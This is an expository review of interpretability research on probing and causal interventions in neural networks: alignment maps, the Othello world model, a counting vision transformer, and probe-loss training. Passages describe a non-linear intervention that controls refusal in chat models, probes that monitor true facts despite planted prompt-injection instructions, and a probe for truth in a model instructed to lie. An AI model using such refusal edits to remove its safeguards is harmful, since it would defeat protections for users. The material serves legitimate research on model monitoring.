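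### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. The theorem also covers only networks that solve the task. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran experiments that replaced the rotation with a reversible network, a neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output. They could make the map more powerful by adding layers or widening them.

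The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. One causal model computes whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results. When the map was limited to rotations, interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher might take that drop as evidence about where the network stores the two relations. When the map was a reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained copy of the original network, the most powerful map scored over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

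The second task was indirect object identification. A language model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and uses it to return the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the dimensions in the middle layer.

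With a reversible network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of all four sizes, although the two smallest could not learn the task even with full training. The random weights apparently preserve enough information about the sentence for a powerful map to compute the answer and construct a vector that produces it. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not imply this result, which is separate evidence.

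Training did affect how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100 per cent only later, and rotations came close to that only in the fully trained model. The scores for rotations also tracked the model's accuracy on the task more closely than the scores for other maps did. The simplest map that works therefore gives some information about what the network has learned, even though the best score does not.

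Sutter and colleagues also tested networks for which they knew the intended algorithm. The task was to evaluate, for six objects,

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆).

One algorithm evaluates the two brackets and then joins them. Another checks whether x₃ = x₄ and whether either of the other pairs matches, and requires both. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to respond to swaps as the first algorithm would, and another to respond as the second would. At the layer where this training had placed the variables, rotations gave each network a perfect score for the algorithm it was trained on, and scores of about 75 and 65 per cent for the other. When the reversible network replaced the rotations, the scores for the two algorithms were almost equal.

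This experiment is the clearest evidence that limiting the map makes the test more informative. However, training had placed each variable in fixed neurons, which favours rotations. The experiment does not show that rotations would identify the right algorithm in a network that stored its variables non-linearly.

### Limits on probes and limits on maps

Researchers turned to interventions partly to escape the dispute over how strong a probe should be, but the same dispute applies to alignment maps. Like a strong probe, a strong alignment map can compute a property that the network does not store separately, and it can then write a vector that makes the network give the desired answer. The network's later layers do process the new vector in a swap, but this places almost no restriction on the result if every answer has some vector that leads to it.

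Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while those who allow any map can find any algorithm. Between these extremes, they must trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

Some remedies for probing can also be applied to interventions, as Arora and colleagues (2024) did with the idea behind control tasks. For the nine objects, the arbitrary grids could serve as a control. If a class of maps scores as well on a meaningless row and column as on colour and shape, we can learn little about the network from its score on colour and shape. Such a control can show that a map is too powerful, but a researcher still has to decide which of the remaining maps to allow.

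Researchers usually choose a rotation, and the Pythia results give some reason to prefer it because its accuracy rose as the models learned the task. Sutter and colleagues also favor rotations but say that they cannot formally justify the intuition. In some cases a linear map scored higher than the network itself did on the task, which suggests that linear maps too can supply part of the answer. They recommend linear maps when the researcher has other reasons to believe that the variable is stored linearly. A swap test that assumes linearity cannot provide those reasons.

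Both probing and causal interventions therefore need a limit on how the researcher may read the representation, and neither method provides one. The limit has to come from evidence about how later layers use the representation, or from some further requirement on the result.

### Whether the map works on new inputs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an argument by Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) that if almost any mapping between physical states and program states is allowed, it is trivial to say that a physical system runs a program. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this triviality by requiring the mapping to preserve cause and effect. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough for neural networks, because the maps it constructs pass every swap.

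Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small circuit that judges whether two pairs show the same relation. The circuit stores D₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and D₂, which is the final answer. It returns D₂ and never uses D₁. The circuit doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but one can compute this by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal.

Suppose both pairs match, so D₁ and D₂ are both 1, and we want to change only the first relation to "different". We set D₁ to 0. To keep the second relation as it was, we must also set D₂ to 0. The circuit now answers "no", as a causal model with two separate relations would, but we worked out that answer ourselves and wrote it into D₂.

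Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to say that the circuit implements the causal model. In their view, implementation is always relative to the maps one allows, and a researcher can learn how to control the system even from an odd map. But the odd map lacks explanatory value. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do on inputs they have not tried, or after further training, and a causal model explains the network well if it helps them predict this. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too, provided they can tell up from down.

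They also suggest that the maps in the theorem are hard to find, and say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with reversible networks of several layers. That is true of only one of the three causal models in the relations task, the one that stores the first object itself instead of a relation. Accuracy for that model stayed near 50 per cent. In a follow-up, the reversible network could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55 per cent even on its training examples. It found nearly perfect maps for the other two causal models, so the difficulty of learning a map does not protect the test in general.

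Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard, but its strength depends on how much they differ from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues measured their main results on held-out sentences, and untrained language models still scored 100 per cent. However, those sentences could share names with the training sentences. When the test sentences used entirely different names, the researchers could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the reversible network still scored 100 per cent and rotations scored reasonably high.

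Changing the names is a useful test because the causal model's variable does not depend on them. A map that works only for familiar names has probably learned something about particular people and sentences, while one that also works for new names has found a pattern at least partly separate from them. The result shows that testing on new names can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one when testing on new sentences cannot. However, it comes from one task and one layer of one model, so other maps for untrained networks might not fail in this way.

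Something similar works for the nine objects. Suppose the researcher leaves the blue triangle out when choosing the map. The non-linear list has no entry for it, so there is no reason to expect swaps that involve it to succeed. If the network has the factored code, the swap that works for the other eight objects also works for the blue triangle. This resembles testing probes on held-out combinations, except that success now depends on how the network's later layers process the result.

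Two benchmarks allow a fair comparison of methods for locating variables in language models by testing them on shared tasks. RAVEL, from 2024, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing the others. Part of MIB, from 2025, tests how well methods can match the variables of a given causal model to parts of a network. However, a very flexible map might also do well on these benchmarks if the test inputs resemble the training inputs, so a high rank does not settle which maps researchers should allow.

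Predicting a network's behavior is a more direct test. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables in a network using only linear maps and found that this helped predict its behavior on variants of a task. For example, a model that determines whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Canadian dollars or in Turkish lira. If the new price produces the right value of the stored variable, the model should answer correctly. A map that only encodes the researcher's answers for known inputs would do little to help predict this.

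### Non-linear interventions in 2026

Although these problems remain unsolved, researchers have begun to use non-linear maps to change what large language models do. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, starts from the common practice of adding a fixed direction to a model's activations. In rotated coordinates this amounts to adding a number to one coordinate. Kim replaces the rotation with an invertible neural network f, so that the intervention becomes

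h ← f⁻¹(f(h) + αe),

where e picks out one coordinate of the new space and α sets how far to move along it. A straight step in the new space can follow a curve in the original one, such as the circles on which some networks place numbers. Kim trains f with interchange interventions, taking α from the difference between the two inputs.

Some features do not correspond to any particular output word, so the causal model's answer cannot serve as the training target. For these, Kim picks places in later layers where the activations differ between inputs with and without the feature, then trains the intervention to move all of those activations toward their usual values for inputs with the feature.

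In tests on whether two chat models refuse requests, editing one position with the non-linear map had about as much effect as linear methods that edited hundreds of positions or more. A linear map trained with the same loss had almost no effect. Kim concludes that the models contain a non-linear feature that governs refusal. If so, this feature would be a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, which Geiger and colleagues had not yet seen.

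The evidence for control is stronger than for such a variable, because a more powerful map may succeed by computing more of the change itself. Kim addresses this by repeating the training at different layers. The intervention worked best in the middle layers and largely failed in the early ones, so the map was not powerful enough to succeed everywhere. But a map may also fail in an early layer because many more layers follow, which makes the effect of a change harder to control. Training the same kind of map on a randomly initialised copy of the model would be a more direct check.

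## Studies that probed and intervened on the same network

Probing and intervening at the same place in a network can show that a variable is decodable and used, decodable but not used, used but hardly decodable, or neither decodable nor used. The result depends on the place and the methods, so a single network can produce all four.

### A network that counts objects

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in images containing one to ten of them. The network counted perfectly on the training and test images. It divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch and for a CLS token, an extra position that gathers information from the whole image and supplies the answer.

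Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from a single vector. They intervened with activation patching, copying vectors between runs on two images that were identical except that one lacked some of the shapes. In the simplest pair, one image contained shapes A and B and the other only shape A. The same pattern appeared across 20 pairs.

| Vector | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does copying the vector change the answer? |
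|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | early | poorly | no |
| Shape A | middle | weakly | yes |
| CLS token | middle | yes, over 90% | no |
| Shape A | final | yes, over 90% | no |
| CLS token | final | yes | yes |

The second row shows the most surprising result. When Huang and Chang copied shape A's vector in the middle layers from the image with two shapes to the image with one, the answer for the one-shape image changed from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed 2 to 1. Shape A is in the same place in both images, so copying a vector that described only that shape would have changed nothing. The vector must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the image.

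Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the shapes to the CLS token. The CLS token already contains a good estimate of the count, but replacing it doesn't stop later layers from adding information from the original shapes. By the final layers the transfer is over, and the network no longer uses the vectors for the shapes, although they still contain the count. Unused information like this is common in transformers because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

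### Decodable and used: the Othello board

The best-known case in which both tests succeed is a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board.

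In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised sequences.

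They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

| Probe | Lowest error, trained network (%) | Lowest error, untrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| One hidden layer | 1.7 | 25.4 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped on the untrained network, so the probe's strength alone cannot explain the 1.7 per cent.

To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent until the probe's prediction for one square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the edit in five successive layers because, after a single edit, later layers could still use information about the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N highest-ranked moves, and counted every missing legal move and every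 illegal move as an error. In 1,000 cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where legal play could never produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is much stronger evidence than a change in the output alone. The probe was trained only on the squares, not on which moves should follow, so the edits could not have written the right moves directly into the network, as a flexible alignment map can. The impossible boards also contained combinations of discs that the network had never processed in training, so it must have combined the squares by a fairly general rule.

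Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this conclusion depended on how the probe's labels described the board. Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was 99.6 per cent accurate on held-out games. With black and white labels, a linear probe reached 75.0 per cent and a probe with a hidden layer reached 98.7 per cent.

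A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let r be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = r × t.

Suppose a linear probe computes a score ar + dt + b that should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A black disc has either r = t = 1 or r = t = −1, and the scores for these two cases add up to 2b, so b must be positive. A white disc has either r = 1 and t = −1 or the reverse, and those scores also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply r by t, but then the probe computes the colour from variables that the network stores in another form.

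The relative labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a square by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than with gradient edits. When they removed a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02. So the directions the probe used to read a square could also be used to change it. Some parts of the network's attention layers attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the relative coding.

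Further studies suggest that more than one network encodes the Othello board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked even on a single-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game. Without supervision, they matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and they found that the models had learned similar board features. These results add to the evidence that the board can be decoded from a network's internal states, but the evidence that networks use this information still comes mainly from the editing experiments.

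The network may not always use the whole board to choose its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the legal moves increasingly became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board did. By then fewer than half of the squares are empty, and the number keeps falling, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the board in this part of the game still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves. An intervention can therefore show that a variable can determine the answer even when the network would normally have reached it another way.

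### Simulators of video games

The Othello studies encouraged researchers to look for similar representations in networks that learn from images. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that simulate video games by predicting future frames. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and processes them with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise. For Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 frames and scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

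| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS, best layer | DIAMOND, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.9989 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| Game score | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

We learn little from the near-perfect results for the paddle and the score, since a linear probe does almost as well on the pixels. The ball's position is more informative, but in IRIS a probe can recover most of it before the transformer. Probing the part that converts frames into tokens already gives 0.83 for the horizontal position.

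The comparison with an untrained network probably exaggerates how much training improved the representations. Probes on the untrained network gave R² values below −1 for all four variables. The value for the game score was −1.18, even though the score can be read almost perfectly from the pixels. Random layers usually preserve much of their input, so these probes had probably overfitted.

To test whether IRIS uses the information the probes decoded, Zhang moved its fifth-layer activations along each probe's direction and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Larger moves produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96. But many directions unrelated to the ball would show the same pattern, because a larger disturbance usually has a larger effect. A better test would check whether moving the activations along the ball's direction makes the ball appear in the corresponding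 new place, and would compare the effect with that of random directions. The results show that the ball's position can be decoded and that moving activations along the probe's direction changes the network's predictions, but not yet that the network uses this direction to represent the ball's position.

### Facts that combine several words

A game board has a fixed set of squares, but a text can mention any number of people and things. With text, the earlier problem of the red circle and the blue square is therefore unavoidable, because finding the right words in a representation does not show how they are combined. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

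Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) combine probing with intervention in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Given a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their method first reads the names and occupations with ordinary probes. It then compares the words' representations within a binding subspace, where words that belong together have similar vectors. "Greg" should be close to "nurse" and far from "physicist", which lets the probe recover that Greg is a nurse. The researchers used interventions to find this subspace, identifying it by its effect on the model's answers.

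The propositional probes, trained on simple sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In three settings where the model's answers did not match the text, including attacks that planted misleading instructions in the prompt, the facts decoded by the probes still matched it. The model can therefore correctly represent who does what while something else determines its answer. This could make the probes useful for monitoring. It also means that a variable that controls a model's answers in ordinary conditions may not control them in others.

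### Decodable without selective control

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for directions that models trained on both text and images use when they solve spatial problems in text. In each model, they took the difference between the average representations of text and of images. They then removed some or all of each representation's component along that direction while the model worked on a text-only task. One task was to follow written directions, and a control task was to evaluate logical expressions. They measured selective damage as

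change in accuracy on the control task − change in accuracy on the spatial task.

A positive number means that accuracy fell more on spatial reasoning. In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy on written directions by 27.6 points and raised it on logical expressions by 5.6, a difference of 33.2 points. Removing any of 101 random directions had a smaller effect.

BAGEL, another of the models, has one path for understanding images and another for generating them, and both feed into the same language network. Removing half of the component along the generation path's direction caused selective damage of 16.8 points. Doing the same for the understanding path gave −10.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Yet a probe that could use only the understanding path's direction had an accuracy of 0.73, 2.65 standard deviations above random directions. Information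 was therefore readable along this direction, although partly removing it did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

The likely reason is that this direction lay close to the one along which the representations varied most (cosine above 0.85), and many kinds of information share such a direction. Zhang and colleagues also removed larger subspaces from the understanding path. Removing 16 dimensions lowered accuracy by 32.3 points on control tasks and 19.7 on spatial ones. The model clearly depended on something in that subspace, but spatial information was not stored there separately from other information. Even the more successful generation direction was not purely spatial, since removing part of it also lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 53.6 points.

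Their results on another model, Chameleon-30B, show how a failed intervention can mislead. A direction calculated from the table of token vectors had no selective effect at any of 19 combinations of layer and strength. The researchers then recalculated the direction by running real images through the model. Removing the new direction from the middle layers reduced accuracy on written directions from 57.6 to 24.0 per cent, but accuracy on logical expressions only from 55.6 to 55.2 per cent. The first intervention failed because the direction was poorly estimated, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the model did not use the information.

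*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between models in storytelling. The researchers generated 500 stories with each of four language models and labelled the main events by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the outside world. In all four models, linear probes on the activations predicted the type of the next event before it began, and did so better than predictors that used only the text so far. Gemma had the highest average precision, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones, at 0.754, compared with 0.701 for OLMo.

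Jung and colleagues then added the probe's direction for events between characters to the activations throughout the writing of new stories. In OLMo, this raised or lowered the share of such events as intended. However, it worked only at strengths of at least 16 times the normal standard deviation along that direction, and the stories lost some quality. Gemma showed no comparable effect in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, even though its future events were easier to read with a probe. Gemma may still use the information through another direction or at another layer, and the large steps needed in OLMo raise the usual concern that the resulting activations were unnatural.

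### The directions for reading and changing a variable

A probe can find the best direction for reading a variable even when that is the wrong direction for changing it. Suppose a layer stores two independent variables, z and n, as

h = (z + n, n).

Later layers recover n from the second coordinate and z by subtracting the second from the first. The probe direction w = (1, −1) reads z perfectly, because w · h = z. If we add w to the representation, we get

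(z + n + 1, n − 1).

Later layers now compute z + 2 and n − 1, so both variables have changed. Removing the component along w gives (n + z/2, n + z/2). Later layers then compute 0 for z, as intended, but n + z/2 for n. Anyone who measured only z would think the intervention had worked perfectly. To raise z by 1 and leave n alone, we should add (1, 0). This is also the difference between the average representations for z = 1 and z = 0, unless n tends to vary with z, in which case the difference also includes the change in n.

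Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined such a gap within a probe for truth. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they had instructed to give incorrect answers to true-or-false questions. The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. To break it into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a small number of learned directions, called features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active to degree fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

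w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, which is a small share but far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. They then removed different sets of 16 features and recorded how often the model's answer changed and how much the probe's score moved.

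| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Model most sensitive to them | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The third row shows the mismatch most clearly. The features most aligned with the probe's direction moved the probe's score more than three times as far as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. A probe may give weight to features that are only correlated with truth, and alignment doesn't account for how active a feature usually is.

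The paper's title suggests a sharper separation than its results support. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction affects the model. The first set in the table, which the researchers chose by combining alignment with activity, had the largest effect on both the answers and the probe. The study shows that large probe weights are a poor guide to which features matter, at least in one layer of one model. It also illustrates that researchers can learn little from a changed answer about what changed in the model. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features high in both rankings for 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the removal did not make the model honest.

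### Used but hardly decodable

The counting network's middle-layer vectors for shapes strongly affected the answer, although linear probes could barely read the count from them. The probes may have done poorly partly because Huang and Chang had only 750 training images, which is few for vectors of 768 numbers. However, the same number of images was enough to read the count from the CLS token, so the count was at least much harder to extract from the shapes.

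Their tests with more shapes suggest that each vector carried only part of the answer. In one case the original image had four shapes and the altered image had only one. Copying the vector for the remaining shape from the original raised the answer from 1 to 2. Copying the vector for one of the missing shapes as well raised it to 3 in some layers, but adding the vector for a second missing shape never raised it to 4. If the first vector had contained the full count in a form the network used, copying it alone should have changed the answer to 4.

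Part of a network can affect a variable the network computes even if that variable can't be decoded from that part. Suppose one part stores u, another stores z − u, and the output adds them to get z. If u is independent of z, the first part alone contains no information about z, yet replacing u with its value from another input changes the output. So if swapping a whole vector changes the output, the network uses something in that vector, but it may be only one of the quantities used to compute the variable. An interchange intervention also checks whether the new output matches the causal model's prediction.

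### Neither decodable nor used

In the early layers of the counting network, linear probes did poorly on the CLS token, and copying its vector did not change the answer. The same probe and intervention both worked on that token in later layers, so the early failures are probably not due to inadequate methods. It is reasonable to conclude that in the early layers, the count has not yet reached the CLS token in a form the network uses.

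At this stage, the early vectors collectively contain the information needed to work out the count, but no single vector yet contains the count as a variable. The vectors encode where each shape is, so a probe that received all of them could add up the shapes. The network also uses this information, since copying a missing shape's vector into an early layer raised the answer from 1 to 2.

### Accurate states and an incoherent map

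Even when a probe can read a network's current state, the network's states may not be consistent with one another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using tasks that included predicting the turns in taxi journeys through New York. The models almost always predicted legal turns, and probes could recover the current location from their activations.

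The researchers then compared routes. If two routes end at the same junction, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different junctions, it should allow some continuation after one but not the other. The models often failed these tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained many streets that could not exist. The models also performed poorly on detours.

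A probe for location can succeed in these conditions because it only needs each place to have a pattern that differs from those of other places. The rest of the network might still treat two visits to the same junction differently, because the vectors also contain traces of the route. Similarly, in the table code for coloured shapes, a probe could find colour although later layers did not handle all red objects alike. Interventions on single inputs might not reveal the problem either, unless the researchers tried many routes to the same place.

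### An order for the tests

These studies support a sequence in which each test addresses a possibility that the previous one leaves open.

1. **Fit the same probe to the raw input and to an untrained network.** This shows whether training made the variable easier to read. In Breakout, the comparison with pixels would have ruled out the paddle and the score as evidence straight away.
2. **Try other ways of coding the variable, and test the probe on combinations of values that it has not met.** A linear probe for black and white discs would have led researchers to the wrong conclusion about the form of the Othello board. Success on new combinations adds evidence that the network codes the variable in the same way whatever the others are.
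3. **Swap whole vectors at each layer and position.** This shows where the network still depends on the information, and so separates a signal in transit from a leftover.
4. **Change only the variable, and predict the new answer in advance.** The swap of a whole vector leaves open what in the vector mattered. A correct prediction, together with failures for random directions of the same size, ties the effect to the variable itself.
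5. **Measure other variables and other tasks after the same change.** An intervention can produce the predicted answer and still damage much else, as the generation direction in BAGEL did. Only this test can show that the network stores the variable in a way that lets it change separately.
6. **Compare many inputs that should lead to the same state, and test states that are rare or impossible.** The earlier tests can all succeed on ordinary examples even if the network handles equivalent states differently. The taxi models failed this kind of comparison, while the Othello network passed the part of it that concerns impossible boards.

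Researchers who don't know where to probe can run the third test before the second, since swapping vectors may narrow down the places to look. They should run the second test before the fourth, because an intervention along a badly chosen direction can fail even in a network that uses the variable.

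## Training with a probe loss

The methods described so far mostly inspect a network after training. Researchers can also use a probe during training, to make the network store a chosen variable in a form the probe can read. Ordinary probing uses the probe's errors to adjust only the probe, while training with a probe loss uses them to adjust the network as well.

Training with a probe loss requires the probe's errors to reach the network, so training the two at the same time is not enough. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) trains a linear probe alongside an image network but puts a stop-gradient between them, which blocks those errors. The network received no information from the labels, and the probe adjusted to the network without influencing it. Without the stop-gradient, this would have been training with a probe loss. The probe classified 80.1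 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a fresh probe fitted after training classified 79.8 per cent correctly.

### What the two terms constrain

The network then learns from a sum of two losses:

L(θ, φ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_probe(h(θ), φ).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, φ for the probe's coefficients, and h for the representation at the chosen layer. The weight λ sets how much the probe's errors count. The task loss constrains only the network's output, so the network can compute a good output in any way. The probe loss requires that the probe can predict the chosen variable from h.

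For a linear probe W and a variable with the numerical value f, the probe loss is usually the squared error ‖Wh − f‖². Its gradient with respect to h is

2λ Wᵀ(Wh − f).

Training passes this gradient back to the earlier layers, which compute h. Weights used only in the later layers receive no gradient from the probe loss, because it doesn't depend on them.

A probe loss also can't push a network towards more structure than its probe can detect. Suppose a network uses the table code for the nine coloured shapes, and we add one linear probe for colour and another for shape. Both probes can already predict without error, so the loss is no lower for the factored code than for the table code. The gradient is zero, and training leaves the table code as it is.

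The choice of λ also matters. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) analyzes how a second task affects the error on the main one in a two-layer linear network. The effect depends on how closely the two tasks' output weights are correlated, and weighting the second task more heavily helps when its labels are less noisy than the main task's. But a heavier weighting also raises the effective learning rate, so a change in performance may come partly from larger training steps.

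### Deep supervision, multi-task learning and concept bottlenecks

Researchers trained hidden layers directly before they used the method for interpretability. In 2015, Lee and colleagues introduced deep supervision, which attaches extra classifiers to a network's hidden layers, has them predict the same label as the final layer, and trains the network on their errors too. The technique spread through computer vision, particularly medical imaging. Multi-task learning trains one network on several tasks, using shared layers and separate outputs. A probe loss combines the two ideas by attaching a small classifier to a hidden layer and training it to predict something other than the network's final answer.

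Koh and colleagues went further in 2020 with concept bottleneck models. These models first predict human-named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. Training uses one loss for the concepts and another for the answer. The concepts are therefore part of the main route from input to output, which a probe loss leaves unchanged.

### A world model for Flappy Bird

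Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, tested whether a probe loss would help a network learn how the game Flappy Bird works. In the game, a bird must fly through the gaps between pipes, and the player can only flap or do nothing. The input was 180 distances from the bird to the nearest obstacle in different directions, rather than images. A separate network compressed these distances into eight numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one moment to the next, was then trained to predict the next eight numbers from the current ones and the player's action. In some runs, linear probes also estimated the bird's height, vertical speed and angle from the hidden state, and Zahorodnii added their squared error to the loss.

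The prediction loss fell on both training and test games as λ rose from 0 to 64, even though a higher λ put more weight on the probe loss. Zahorodnii trained 20 networks for each value of λ. A network with λ = 64 predicted about as well as a network twice its size with λ = 0. When the networks received their own predictions instead of input from the game, the predictions of those trained with the probe loss became inaccurate more slowly while the bird was between pipes, but not while it was passing through them.

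The probe loss made the bird's height, speed and angle easier to decode, as intended. More surprisingly, it did the same for features of the game that the loss did not include. Probes decoded these features better from the network trained with λ = 64 than from an untrained network, but the network trained with λ = 0 showed no such improvement, even though it had learned to predict distances.

The improvement may have come from information that the network received and its rival did not. *Improving World Models using Supervision with Co-Evolving Linear Probes*, another version of the study, describes the probes' targets in its abstract as additional observations and the agent's position. The probe loss may also have helped by making training more stable. Only 10 per cent of the 256-unit networks with λ = 0 completed 500 passes through the data without diverging, compared with 62.5 per cent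 of those with λ = 64. A useful control would be a probe loss with equally regular but irrelevant targets, such as the bird's height and speed in a different game. If that also stabilised training and improved prediction, the content of the variables would matter less than it seems.

Zahorodnii measured how well probes could decode the variables but did not test whether the network used them. The recurrent design gives some reason to expect that it did. A single set of distances doesn't reveal the bird's speed, so the probe loss trains the network to carry information forward from earlier moments. But the network could do this without using the stored speed to predict distances. One could test this by replacing the part of the hidden state that encodes speed with the same part from a faster moment, then checking whether the predicted distances change as they would for a faster bird.

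### Keeping words readable in a language model

In the preprint *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) applied a probe loss to language models. The method, called RECAP, is meant to let people check claims about a model's activations against the activations themselves. Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on 500 million tokens of text. Linear heads, which are probes trained together with the model, used the sixth layer's activations to predict whether each of K common content words had appeared among the last 64 tokens. They also predicted which of the K words, if any, was eight tokens back.

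A head might succeed because it and the model had adapted to each other, so Dingeto measured decodability only with fresh probes fitted after training. The table gives these probes' AUROC for the chosen words. "Balanced" means the loss gave extra weight to the rarer cases where a word was present.

| Training | Rise in language-modelling loss (nats) | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|
| No heads | – | 0.77–0.80 |
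| 8 words, unbalanced, λ = 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 words, unbalanced, λ = 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 words, balanced, λ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 words, balanced, λ = 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

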